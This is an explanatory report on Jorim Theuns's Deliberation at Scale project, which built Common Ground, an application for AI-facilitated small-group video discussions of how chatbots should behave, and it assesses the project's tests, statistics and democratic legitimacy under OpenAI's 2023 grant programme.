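# Jorim Theuns and Deliberation at Scale: AI-facilitated public input on AI behaviour

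## OpenAI's 2023 call for public input and the team that answered it

Jorim Theuns is the chief executive and co-founder of Dembrane, a company in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, that makes software for public participation. In 2023 he led Deliberation at Scale, a project to test whether large numbers of ordinary people could discuss how AI systems such as ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded it along with nine other projects. The team built a web application in which strangers met in small video calls to discuss short statements about AI. An AI program acted as facilitator, keeping the discussion going as a trained person normally would. The team called the application Common Ground, and the project later took that name too.

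Dembrane was only months old at the time. Theuns founded it in 2023 with Evelien Nieuwenburg, according to *Gerard & Anton winner Dembrane aims to make democratic processes accessible*, a profile on the Dutch technology news site IO+. OpenAI held a demonstration day for the ten teams that September. The speaker list published with the recording, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), gives his title as "Founder | Systems Lead". His biography in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), which he co-wrote with Chwalisz, McKinney and others, gives his present role as CEO and co-founder.

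Before the grant, the two founders worked mostly with paper. After a climate workshop left the municipalities of Eindhoven and Helmond with two thousand Post-it notes, Dembrane digitised the notes and linked them to existing projects so that officials could see what residents cared about. In Innovation Origins' *At Dembrane they turn a mountain of Post-its into action*, Theuns recalled that residents, entrepreneurs and farmers wanted to know how much money from which budget went to which part of the climate transition. The municipalities had not included this in their plans. The same officials would probably not have asked about it in a questionnaire either, which is one reason someone might prefer a conversation to a survey.

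### Why an AI company would ask the public

The law leaves open most of what a chatbot should do when a user asks it to criticise a politician or wants comfort after a bereavement, so the company's staff decide. OpenAI objected to this arrangement in its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023): "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions." One of its examples was a question that engineering skill cannot answer: whether an AI system's default persona should reflect the median person in the world, the median person in the user's country, or something else entirely.

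The idea also grew out of a meeting in early May 2023, described by Perrigo (2024) in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, at which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba sought help from Colin Megill, a co-founder of the online platform Polis. Polis participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software looks for the statements with wide agreement. OpenAI published its call later that month, with Zaremba as the first of its seven authors. Teddy Lee, who helped run the programme, told VentureBeat (*Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*) that the company funded outside teams partly to see its own blind spots.

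Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to one another and work towards a shared judgement. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether ChatGPT should give medical advice. A survey can put the question to thousands of people in a day, but some may never have considered it before. The company would learn how many said yes, but little about what would change their minds. In a deliberation, someone inclined to say no might hear from a person who lives hours away from a doctor, and someone inclined to say yes might hear from a nurse who has seen the harm bad advice does. Even if neither changed their mind, both would have considered an objection to their view. OpenAI defined deliberation as a process in which people come to understand each other's views and then reconsider their own. It considered a deliberation successful if it ended in more agreement or a deeper understanding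 of the disagreement.

The best-known form of organised deliberation is the citizens' assembly, in which a group of residents, chosen by lottery to broadly resemble the population, learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. Chwalisz and colleagues put the number of such assemblies, juries and related forums at over 1,000 worldwide. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* points out that people chosen by lottery also have no donors to please and no re-election to worry about, and that the process gives them time to study the issue in depth.

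That time is expensive, and an assembly is small. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, the field's central structural problem is that small groups can have high-quality discussions but leave almost everyone out, while referendums and online consultations reach many people but get little depth from each. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds political equality as a third goal that trades off with depth and reach, an idea it takes from the political scientist James Fishkin. Anyone may join an open online forum, for example, but equality suffers because the people who turn up and talk most are rarely typical.

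AI might ease these trade-offs, though people who say so can mean quite different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Perrigo and a colleague in November 2023 that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences." Taken literally, this describes a very large survey in which each person talks to a machine and nobody has to listen to anybody else. Theuns described a different aim when he introduced his project at the demonstration day. His team wanted very large-scale deliberation that would stay open-ended and conversational and, above all, empower the people taking part.

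### The brief

OpenAI published the call on 25 May 2023. Its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each, and anyone could apply, with or without a background in AI or social science. Each team had to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then reaches a decision by a transparent method, but it let the applicants choose the method.

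The company also supplied sample questions, such as how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes, whether and when it should give medical, financial or legal advice or offer emotional support, and how varied the people should be when someone asks an image generator for "a CEO". OpenAI limited the questions to model behaviour because it could then change a model in line with a recommendation and compare the two versions. It asked for questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. It said the grants were mainly meant to improve the process, rather than to obtain answers, and that the results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now".

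The call's review criteria required applicants to measure the quality of their process, keep out trolls and fake accounts, protect minority opinions, and produce something that a company could act on and an outsider could understand. OpenAI also said that, for the sake of scale, it preferred processes that could run virtually, even though some of the benefits of meeting in person might be lost.

These terms are hard to meet together if "deliberative" is taken seriously. A budget of $100,000 for 500 participants is $200 each, which also has to cover building the software. Common Ground put people in groups of three or four, so 500 participants would make between 125 and 167 conversations, each of which would need a trained facilitator in a conventional process. Using software to facilitate therefore looks more like the only way to run small-group discussions within the brief than like enthusiasm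 for AI. A team that relied on written statements and votes didn't have this problem, because another hundred voters cost it very little.

Applications closed on 24 June, a month after the call. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The Dutch news site Innovation Origins, in an article on the project's final test, put the number at 860. OpenAI's figure is safer to use because the company received the applications, but on either count about one applicant in a hundred succeeded. A joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams. OpenAI says that far more than ten were qualified and that the committee wanted a spread of backgrounds and approaches. Selection therefore shows that the committee considered a proposal good and different from the others, but not necessarily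 one of the ten best.

### The consortium

Dembrane led a consortium that won the grant, according to Participedia's *Dembrane* (2024), an entry in an online reference work on public participation. A user named "jorim" made the earliest listed edit to that entry, so it may well be the company's own account, but it fits the other records. In the code repository for the programme, OpenAI (2023) lists twelve people for Deliberation at Scale, with Theuns first, and no more than six for any other team. News reports at the time oversimplified by describing the money as Dembrane's. IO+'s *Dembrane* (2023), published on 1 August, says the start-up received the grant to develop its own platform further.

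Theuns told the demonstration day that the consortium was "very large" and mostly Dutch. The range of skills the project needed helps explain its size. The team had to build a working video application in a few months, and BMD Studio, a design studio, contributed a creative technologist and a design technologist. The team also had to find participants who resembled the public, and a co-founder of the Sortition Foundation joined it (sortition means selection by lot). Other members included a lawyer and policy adviser on data and AI who had worked for the municipality of Eindhoven and the association of Dutch municipalities, and a researcher who studied how communities collaborate. Dembrane itself knew how to get usable information from group discussions.

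The team had less expertise in social choice theory, the mathematics of combining opinions, which several of the other groups worked on. Theuns said on stage that he found that work inspiring because he had no idea how to do it.

### Process cards and run reports

OpenAI had the ten teams document their work in a common format so that their reports could be compared. Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the programme, had begun developing the format before the grants, and he explained it near the end of the demonstration day. Developers of machine-learning models already publish "model cards", short technical documents that describe what a model does and how well. Ovadya wanted similar documents for democratic processes, so that an AI company could tell whether a given process would fit a decision it had to make.

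The format has two parts:

- A **process card** describes the design. It records what goes into the process and what comes out, its side effects, the criteria for evaluating it, and where it would fit within an organisation's existing way of making decisions. Teams wrote cards for their main process and for the smaller processes inside it.
- A **run report** describes one trial of that design, and what happened when particular people used it on a particular occasion.

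Social Protocols' *Process Card*, which a different team filled in for a consensus-finding method in 2024, gives an idea of the detail. It lists separate version numbers for the process and the card, describes the method as a prototype still undergoing real-world evaluation, and names the statistical tools involved.

Describing the design and the trial separately helps anyone judging such a project. If participants drop out halfway through a discussion, the cause may be the design or a bad connection that evening, and a reader with only a general write-up cannot tell which. The format also lets one team borrow a component from another. Theuns's group could in principle have kept its video calls and used another team's method for combining the results. Ovadya gathered the documents in a shared online "process hub" and acknowledged that the cards were technical papers, still a few weeks from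 completion, and that newcomers would find the hub difficult.

OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 14 July, which gave them 14 weeks before their reports were due on 20 October. At the demonstration day in September, Theuns could show a video of a first version of the application. OpenAI published its summary of all ten projects, together with their code, on 16 January 2024 and announced a new internal team to continue the work.

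### The other nine projects

Most of the teams stayed close to the Polis model. Moats and Ganguly reviewed all ten in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* and found that almost all of them collected statements, had participants vote, and used mathematics to find the points of agreement. They trace the similarity to OpenAI's call, which illustrated a hypothetical system of this kind. Among the exceptions, a University of Washington team had people judge specific cases instead of general principles, and a University of Michigan team built a platform to pay African artists whose work trains AI. Common Ground, from Theuns's team, kept the statements but had participants discuss them in live video calls. Moats and Ganguly regard this social element as the team's main innovation. Participants worked out their views in conversation with others, while most of the other projects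 had people vote in private. The Philippine news organisation Rappler also had people talk to each other, in focus groups held online and in person.

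## Running a small-group discussion with an AI facilitator: the Common Ground design and tests

Everyone in a Common Ground session had to be online at the same time. Participants signed in to the web application, which matched each of them with two or three strangers and put the group on a video call. An AI facilitator supplied statements about AI for the group to discuss, and participants added their own. Each person recorded whether they agreed, and the team then looked for the statements that people agreed on.

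At OpenAI's demonstration day, Theuns said the process should be iterative, open-ended, conversational and empowering. The steps of a session follow fairly directly from these aims, but most of them also made the process harder to run or its results harder to interpret.

### Matching strangers for a live call

The closest long-running comparison is a platform at Stanford University that also hosts video discussions without a human moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, report that more than 30,000 people deliberated on it between 2018 and 2025. They built the platform, so they have a stake in its success, but they openly acknowledge the drawbacks of meeting online. The organiser saves the cost of travel, a venue and catering, but people can take part only if they are free at the scheduled time, have somewhere quiet to sit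 and feel comfortable with the technology. Signing up also takes so little commitment that attendance is hard to predict.

A typed forum avoids the scheduling problem because people can reply whenever they like. Theuns's team accepted the scheduling problem because they wanted participants to have a conversation. On a call, the others can question a speaker, who has to answer on the spot.

Common Ground's groups were also unusually small, with three or four people rather than the 8 to 15 that Gelauff and colleagues recommend. In a half-hour discussion, each person in a group of four can speak for seven and a half minutes, compared with two and a half in a group of twelve, so people in small groups have more time to explain themselves.

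A small group also contains fewer points of view. Suppose one person in five holds a certain opinion. If the application forms groups at random, 41% of four-person groups will have nobody who holds it, compared with 7% of twelve-person groups. Four people may therefore agree on a statement only because everyone who would have objected was on a different call. An organiser can reduce this risk by giving the same statement to several groups.

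### What the AI facilitator did

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) describe the facilitator in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, drawing on the team's first report. Common Ground used language models to give the group something to talk about and to moderate the discussion, partly by keeping people on topic. Human facilitators can do this too, but the final test had enough participants for roughly 110 to 150 calls, so the team would have needed that many trained people on the same evening unless it staggered the calls.

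Keeping people on topic can conflict with keeping a discussion open-ended. If a group asked to discuss medical advice starts talking about who profits from it, the facilitator has to judge whether they have gone off topic or found the real issue. A strict facilitator might have cut off the residents at Dembrane's climate workshop who asked about budgets.

A facilitator program that follows a spoken conversation also depends on speech recognition. OpenAI reports that Rappler, another of the ten teams, had trouble transcribing its focus groups because the available tools performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. A process like Common Ground could therefore have a worse facilitator when moved to another language, even if the design stays the same.

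The software on the Stanford platform has a more modest role. It manages the agenda and the order of speakers, and it privately encourages quiet participants to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has barely discussed. The call has no moderator character because the designers want the group to take charge of its own conversation.

Two randomised trials have compared this arrangement with other formats. Gelauff and colleagues report that Grönlund and colleagues assigned people in Finland to deliberate in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. Reul and colleagues compared audio-only online discussion with in-person discussion in Nepal and also found mostly similar shifts.

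This is good evidence that a discussion can work without a human moderator. It is weaker evidence for Common Ground, because its groups were at most half the recommended Stanford size and its language models supplied material for the discussion as well as moderating it. In 2026, Theuns, Chwalisz and colleagues asked how such technology could strengthen people's own capacity to deliberate.

### Rappler's typed alternative

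Rappler also built a chat room, aiDialogue, in which members of its focus groups typed to a language model. As Lazar and Manuali describe it, the model asked questions, followed up on the answers and summarized what people had said. Rappler then had the model propose policy ideas from the conversations and summaries, and participants voted on the ideas individually.

Typing leaves a written record with no transcription errors, and nobody needs a camera or a fast connection. A shy person may also find it easier to type an unpopular opinion than to say it to three strangers. The drawback is that participants mainly answer the model, whereas on a video call they mainly answer each other.

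Lazar and Manuali give a reason to care about this difference, although they were arguing against a more radical proposal to have AI models stand in for voters. They argue that engaging directly with someone who disagrees, seeing the matter from their side and adjusting one's own view as a result is valuable in itself. Someone who reads a good summary of the opposing view may learn the same arguments without dealing with the person who holds them.

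Rappler's model drafted the policy ideas, whereas participants wrote most of the statements in Common Ground's final test. Lazar and Manuali warn that language models tend to pick up common points and miss rare but important ones. They also suspect that some model-written statements win wide support because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. Participants' statements may be clumsy or repeat what another group has written, but each expresses a point someone wanted to make. However, letting everyone write produces more statements, so each one gets fewer votes.

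### The third test

The team tested its process three times. The last test took place on a Thursday evening, and Innovation Origins' *Common Ground* (2023) quotes figures for it from a LinkedIn post by team member CeesJan Mol. The last three rows of the table come from dividing Mol's figures by one another.

| Third test | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 449 |
| Opinions recorded | 6,835 |
| Statements | 602 |
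| Statements the team said people agreed on | 226 |
| Opinions per participant | about 15 |
| Opinions per statement | about 11 |
| Share of statements with agreement | 38% |

OpenAI's brief required 500 participants, so the first two tests would have had to supply at least another 51.

Mol wrote that the new video application worked, and it did in one important sense, since several hundred people used it on one evening a few months after the grant began and gave thousands of answers. Mol also concluded that engaging with each other on Common Ground "promotes opinion-building". The figures can't establish that, because they count opinions at one point in time. To find out whether discussion helped people form or change their opinions, the team would have needed to ask them the same questions beforehand.

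Fifteen opinions per person is also a lot for a discussion. An hour-long call would leave four minutes per statement, or one minute for each member of a group of four. In a minute, people can react to a statement and perhaps give a reason, but they have little time to consider other people's reasons. If they voted on some statements without discussing them, they would have had more time for the rest, but part of the result would have come from something closer to a survey.

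In one of two complaints Mol quoted, a participant reported that "some of the participants left the group in the middle of the discussion". This disrupts a small group more than a large one. If one person in ten leaves early, about a third of four-person groups will lose somebody, and a group of three that loses one member has only two people left to talk. Those who leave may also differ from those who stay. If people who feel outnumbered leave first, the remaining votes will show more agreement than the group had.

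Another participant got no response from the group and "wasn't sure if they could see my answers". The application may have failed to show the answers, or the others may have seen them and said nothing. Either way, the experience was much like answering a private poll, although the platform was meant to have people respond to each other. A technical fault would need a repair and perhaps a visible sign that an answer has arrived. If the group was silent, the facilitator could ask someone to reply. Stanford's platform has a help desk, described by Gelauff and colleagues, where a confused participant can ask for help while still following the discussion.

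Two quotations show that these problems occurred, but Mol doesn't report how many people had either one. An organiser would want to know how many groups the problems affected.

### What 11 votes can support

The main result of the test is the 226 agreed statements, but their significance depends on the rule for counting a statement as agreed. Mol's post, as Innovation Origins quotes it, doesn't include that rule. The team's final report and code, linked from OpenAI's repository, are the place to look for it, as well as for the language models used and the results of the first two tests.

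An example shows how much uncertainty comes with so few votes. Suppose that 11 people voted on a statement and 9 of them agreed. (The 9 is invented for illustration and is not project data.) The share in favour is 82%, but another 11 people might have voted differently. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the level of support in the population from which the voters came:

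(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who agreed (0.82), n is the number of votes (11), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 52% to 95%, so a vote of 9 to 2 is compatible with a population that is nearly unanimous or one that is split almost evenly.

Even this range is too narrow for Common Ground. The formula assumes a random sample of people who made up their minds independently, but these participants voted after talking to each other. One persuasive speaker could have moved a whole group. At the extreme, if every group voted as a block, 11 votes from three groups would carry only as much information as three votes.

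People in a deliberation should be able to change each other's minds, so this kind of influence is acceptable. But because of it, an organiser should report how many groups discussed a statement as well as how many people voted on it. If each person voted once on a statement, an average of 11 votes with at most four people to a group means that at least some statements reached several groups. Putting a statement to several groups fits Theuns's wish for an iterative process and offers some protection against a persuasive speaker.

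With 602 statements, some could also count as agreed by chance. If the public were evenly divided on every statement and 11 people voted independently on each, about 20 statements would pass by luck under a nine-vote threshold. Under a simple majority of six, 301 would pass, which is more than the team's 226. Mol wrote that the team could "confidently" say people agreed, which suggests a stricter rule than a bare majority. Under a strict rule, luck could not explain most of the 226, although nobody could tell from the vote totals alone which ones had passed by luck.

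Eleven votes per statement is only an average. If 50 of the statements had received 60 votes each, the other 552 would have averaged about seven. The 449 participants could have cast about 270,000 votes on the 602 statements, and they cast 2.5% of them.

Other teams faced the same shortage of votes. In the Collective Dialogues project, people discussed AI policy by text on a platform called Remesh. Each participant judged a sample of the statements, and the project estimated what they would have said about the rest, according to Lazar and Manuali. A predicted answer isn't a person's considered judgement, but the team also went back to the public at the end to have people deliberate and vote on the finished policies. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reports 75% to 81% support for the guidelines overall, and at least 70%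 to 75% across groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party.

Common Ground could not have produced such a breakdown from 11 votes per statement, because splitting the voters by political party alone might leave three or four people in each group. An organiser who wants to keep the participants' own statements could treat the small-group calls as a first round, remove duplicates from the statements that did well, and ask a much larger sample to vote on a short list.

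### Confidence in the public, and caution about AI

OpenAI credits Theuns's team with two findings, each shared with another team. The first is that taking part in a deliberation on an AI policy issue made people more likely to think that the public could help guide how AI behaves. The Collective Dialogues team found the same.

If this is right, it matters for Theuns's hope that the process would empower people, because someone who thinks the public has nothing useful to contribute has little reason to take part. But OpenAI reports the finding in one sentence, without giving the number of people asked, the wording of the question or the size of the change, or mentioning a control group.

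A control group would be particularly useful here. Gelauff and colleagues note that researchers usually establish that a deliberation has changed opinions by comparing participants with similar people who didn't deliberate. Without that comparison, some of the change could have had other causes. People who have just spent an evening on a discussion may want to believe it was worthwhile, and anyone who left in frustration halfway through may not have answered the final questions. OpenAI also says that many of its teams saw public opinion on AI change from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, so a similar session might have less effect on people who distrust it.

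Two teams found the effect with quite different methods, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one application. But one of those methods was typed, so if the effect is real, people may not need a video call to get it. The extra trouble of running live calls would then need some other justification, such as participants giving better reasons or changing their minds more often.

The second finding came from work with a municipal government and round tables with various stakeholders. OpenAI attributes it jointly to Theuns's team and Recursive Public, a project of the Taiwanese participation network vTaiwan and the British research institute Chatham House. The teams found clear interest in what AI could do for democratic processes, but also caution about how much power or influence democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

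OpenAI doesn't name the municipality, say how many people took part or separate what each team heard, so this is weak evidence about public opinion. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to use an AI facilitator in a town hall. The caution extended to the companies behind the technology, and a better facilitator would not address that, because an official could be happy with how the software ran a discussion and still object to a town depending on OpenAI for it.

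## Judging whether such a process gives the public a legitimate say over AI behaviour

Common Ground gave its participants a say over ChatGPT only if OpenAI changed something because of what they said, however good the facilitator was and however many votes they cast. A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people it affects have reason to accept it because of who had a say in it and how they reached it. At the demonstration day, an OpenAI speaker told the ten teams that the company had to ask who has the authority and legitimacy to build a system that reflects the democratic will. The speaker said OpenAI had given the teams this question because it was not easy.

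### What the team claimed

The team's report on the project is more modest than the name Deliberation at Scale suggests. In a passage that Moats and Ganguly quote, the team wrote that "we might need different tools for different situations". The team believes that democratic input to AI should take many forms and that people have to develop it in and with their local contexts. It also repeated a comment on its original proposal, that being specific to one society and culture might be a strength.

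Bram Delisse, a member of the 2023 team who became process and team lead at Dembrane, made a bigger claim in October 2024. In IO+'s *A sneak preview of the AI Pitch Competition* (2024), Delisse described AI alignment as getting AI systems to think and act as a community would like. The difficulty is partly technical, but a significant part is finding out what the community wants. Delisse hoped that Dembrane would take "a central place in this process" and cited the work with OpenAI as an earlier attempt. The interview was promotional, since IO+ co-produced it with a competition that Dembrane had entered. The report gives the whole team's position and Delisse was speaking for the company, so neither is evidence of Theuns's personal view.

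The two claims are hard to combine when the AI system is ChatGPT. Suppose a group in Eindhoven concludes that a chatbot should refer people with medical questions to their family doctor, while a group in a region with few doctors wants it to answer as fully as it can. Both groups may have deliberated well and reached answers that suit where they live, but a company with one default behaviour has to disappoint one of them. The company can learn from local processes what each community wants, but these processes don't settle what a shared model should do.

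Moats and Ganguly think the trouble starts with OpenAI's programme, which in their view took six things for granted:

- Participation must be scalable.
- It concerns a single, general-purpose model.
- A single form of participation will do.
- The aim is to extract abstract principles.
- People should reach consensus on those principles.
- The participants should be statistically representative.

They based this on OpenAI's call, the ten reports, and interviews or emails with people from six of the teams, including two interviews with the Common Ground team. They quote the passage about different tools because it departs from the assumption that one form of participation is enough.

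In practice the departure was only partial. The team held round tables and worked with a municipality, but everyone who used Common Ground went through much the same procedure. Moats and Ganguly argue that every procedure favours somebody. Public hearings on nuclear power in 1970s Britain, for example, required certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to object on economic grounds. A video call with strangers probably favours people who are comfortable talking to them.

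The assumption about scale applies, since OpenAI required it, but I would not hold that against the project. Moats and Ganguly doubt that organisers must choose between reaching many people and treating each with care. Common Ground expanded by adding calls, so four thousand people could have talked in groups of the same size as four hundred. The difficulty is combining a thousand conversations into one result afterwards.

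### Who took part

According to Moats and Ganguly, the participants came from a representative sample and the project assigned them to groups at random. This is an advantage over an open online forum because it makes it harder for a campaign to flood the process or for friends to fill a call and vote together.

A sample can resemble the population and still leave a small minority with almost no voice. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a test with 449 people will include about nine of its members, so most calls will have none. Moats and Ganguly worry that larger blocs will outvote small minorities. OpenAI had anticipated this problem in a footnote to its call for proposals, which suggested that questions about a minority might require more participants from it. Among the ten teams, only Inclusive AI, led from the University of Illinois, specifically recruited groups that a representative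 sample may neglect. It worked with people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South.

The Common Ground interviewees replied that their procedure could also serve people who live in the same place or jointly own an AI system. A town could therefore invite the residents most affected by a decision instead of a cross-section. But they warned against handing control entirely to the public, because organisers can't expect people to be well informed about both AI and how government works. They suggested that the results might be an opening offer in a conversation with local government, which would give the public much less power than deciding how AI should behave.

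An AI facilitator may also put off people who distrust AI, whose objections a company most needs to hear. On Common Ground, people who thought AI had no place in public life had to accept an AI facilitator to express that view. Inclusive AI found that satisfaction with its process differed between participants who already trusted AI and those who distrusted it. Moats and Ganguly suggest that sceptics may need a human moderator.

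Anyone judging a process also needs to know which public the sample represents. ChatGPT has users in many countries, and even a perfectly representative national sample gives a say to people in only one. Recording who said what would at least let an organiser check whether agreement holds across different groups. Delisse told IO+ that in its later work Dembrane protected privacy by not recording this information. That is sensible for a town meeting, where a resident may want to criticise the mayor, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to find out whether older or religious people shared the majority's view.

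### How well they could deliberate

The Carnegie Endowment says good deliberation requires that participants have the relevant information, can speak and be heard on roughly equal terms, and aim at the common good rather than their own advantage. Groups of three or four help with equal speaking time. The process is weaker on information, as the team's own warning about poorly informed participants implies. A citizens' assembly sets aside time for members to learn before they decide anything. Someone who joins an evening video call to discuss medical advice from chatbots may never have used a chatbot, and the two or three other people in the group can't make up for that if they are equally inexperienced.

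The interviewees conceded that the AI facilitators "could be clunky at times". They said this bothered few participants, and that most people appeared to have a good time and said they had learned something. This is encouraging, but it is the organisers' account of what participants felt. Another of the ten teams, which Moats and Ganguly don't name, found language models less effective than human moderators because they were too deferential to ask tough follow-up questions. People can enjoy a conversation in which nobody challenges them, so a deferential facilitator could well make participants happier while making the deliberation worse.

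A better assessment would look at what people did on the call. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether participants could move from shallow goals to deeper ones, and whether they had enough time to address the issues. An organiser could read a sample of transcripts and count how often someone gave a reason, answered an objection or asked another person a question. The final test averaged about 15 recorded opinions per person, so I would first check whether people had enough time.

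### Whether the statements could change a model

OpenAI wanted results that a company could act on. Moats and Ganguly connect this to constitutional AI, a training method in which people write a list of principles and one AI model uses the list to judge another's answers. Common Ground's agreed statements could supply principles for such a list, but a principle can win wide support and still give a model little guidance. For example, a model could follow the invented principle "AI should be careful with medical questions" either by refusing to discuss a rash or by discussing it at length and adding a warning.

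The summary of the project's report in Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* suggests that this was a problem here too. It lists demands for transparency and accountability, rigorous testing for bias, better public education about AI and more collaboration. An engineer could agree with all of these and still not know which chatbot answers to change. But a journalist's summary is bound to be more general than the 226 statements behind it, so the statements are worth reading before anyone dismisses them. A reader can test a statement by writing two different chatbot answers to the same question and checking whether the statement gives a reason to prefer one of them.

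The University of Washington's Case Law team instead has participants choose between possible responses to specific cases. In one case, a guest has overstayed in the user's apartment, won't leave and has hit the user. The team varies details such as the state where the apartment is located. A developer learns much more about what to do from this method, but it requires a very large number of cases. Common Ground could have done something similar by giving each group two draft answers to argue over.

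Moats and Ganguly also object that the teams asked people for solutions instead of asking about problems. They asked about problems in a small, informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, recruited through personal contacts. After the teachers used ChatGPT to write quiz questions, one pointed out that students might learn to predict the quiz if teachers across the country did the same. The researchers had expected complaints about cultural stereotypes instead. One of the funded teams told them that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or shouldn't do, so OpenAI, as the funder, may be partly responsible for the lack of attention to problems.

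The assumption of consensus fits Common Ground best, because its main result was the number of statements on which people agreed. The other 376 statements might interest a company as much. If people split evenly on whether a chatbot should discuss abortion with a teenager, the developer learns that any default will upset many users. Recursive Public used language models to group related statements and display the range of opinion. vTaiwan, one of the two organisations behind it, treats such statements as a starting point for negotiations in person. The Common Ground team comes closest to addressing this by suggesting a conversation with local government, where officials could take up disagreements as well as agreements.

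### Whether anyone had to act

OpenAI told applicants from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who argued at a London conference that a process cannot be democratic unless it is binding. Without something at stake, she said, these exercises are "merely 'market research'".

I think this goes too far, because it would also rule out most citizens' assemblies, which make recommendations that a government may reject. But voters can remove a government that ignores an assembly, whereas ChatGPT's users can cancel a subscription but can't vote out OpenAI's management. A company's promise to act matters more than a government's because the public has fewer ways to punish a company for inaction.

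Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework describes the range between market research and a binding decision. It ranks arrangements by how much decision-making power an authority, such as an AI company, gives to a democratic process. Their own example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, but the table applies the definitions to medical advice.

| Level | What the authority hands over | What it could mean for medical advice |
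|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | OpenAI writes the rules alone |
| L1 | A chance to inform the decision | OpenAI asks for recommendations and uses those it likes |
| L2 | The drafting of complete rules, which apply unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance | The public's rules take effect unless they fail a safety test that OpenAI announced beforehand |
| L3 | A binding decision, within an agreed remit and if feasible | OpenAI has to adopt the rules |
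| L4 | Binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Every major new model triggers a fresh process |
| L5 | Control over when and how such processes run | A system of public bodies decides when to reopen the rules |

By these definitions, OpenAI set up Deliberation at Scale to reach L1 at most. The company decided to hold the exercise, limited its subject and kept all the power to act on the results. Whether the project reached L1 depends on whether those results informed a decision about a model. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, members of the American public proposed and evaluated principles, and Anthropic used one of the resulting clauses to train a model that it released. Even so, Ovadya and colleagues say only that the project was "arguably" a move from L0 to L1. Common Ground has no comparable result on the content of model behaviour, so I would put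 it at L0 in effect. It is more likely to have informed OpenAI about methods, which the company had said mattered more than the answers.

A higher level isn't always better. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. They also warn that handing power to a weak process can bind an organisation to a bad decision. With an average of 11 votes per statement, OpenAI would have been unwise to promise to adopt whatever Common Ground's participants agreed on. (Ovadya advised the grant programme and several co-authors belonged to other funded teams, so they have an interest in the field's success. The warning cuts against that interest.)

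OpenAI could have made a smaller promise, like the one it made in June 2023, while applications for the grants were still open. It agreed then to be a "committed audience" for a consultation of 1,000 Americans on AI risks. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, this meant joining a round table and considering and responding to the results. Such a promise is still L1, because the company can respond by saying no. But participants would at least learn what happened to their advice, and the company would have to give its reasons in public.

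Delisse saw the same danger in Dembrane's work: people in power might use it to learn a great deal about a community without acting on the community's ideas. Possible remedies were to show every participant the full results automatically or to allow only licensed facilitators to use the tools, but both were still only ideas. Publishing the results would let residents see that a council had ignored them, but it wouldn't oblige the council to act.

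The company that commissions a deliberative project holds some of the power because it sets the question. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviewed projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, covering each company's motive and remit as well as the project's design and outcomes. It is useful to consider motive and remit first, because the commissioner makes important choices before any participant signs in. OpenAI restricted its grants to model behaviour and acknowledged that this left out matters such as AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits. A participant whose main concern was who profits from ChatGPT could raise it on a call, but the programme had no obvious way to act on it.

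Moats and Ganguly report that the Common Ground team, like Recursive Public, thought it important that public participation might serve government regulation instead of a technology company's self-regulation. A government can bind a company, which solves part of the problem, but it also needs people who can run such a process and judge its results. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

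### What OpenAI did with public input afterwards

OpenAI's first reaction was warm. CeesJan Mol of the Common Ground team quoted an email in which the company said it was "so impressed by what you've built" and asked whether the team wanted to discuss further collaboration. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's products. The new team would also keep working with the grant teams, including on pilots that used their prototypes to steer models.

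Team members told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI had been "admirably hands off" with the projects. Many also felt that it wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. The interviews were anonymous by default, so readers can't tell whether the Common Ground team shared that suspicion.

OpenAI's later work centred on the Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it in February 2025, partly in response to outside feedback, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The company also said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people because it wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

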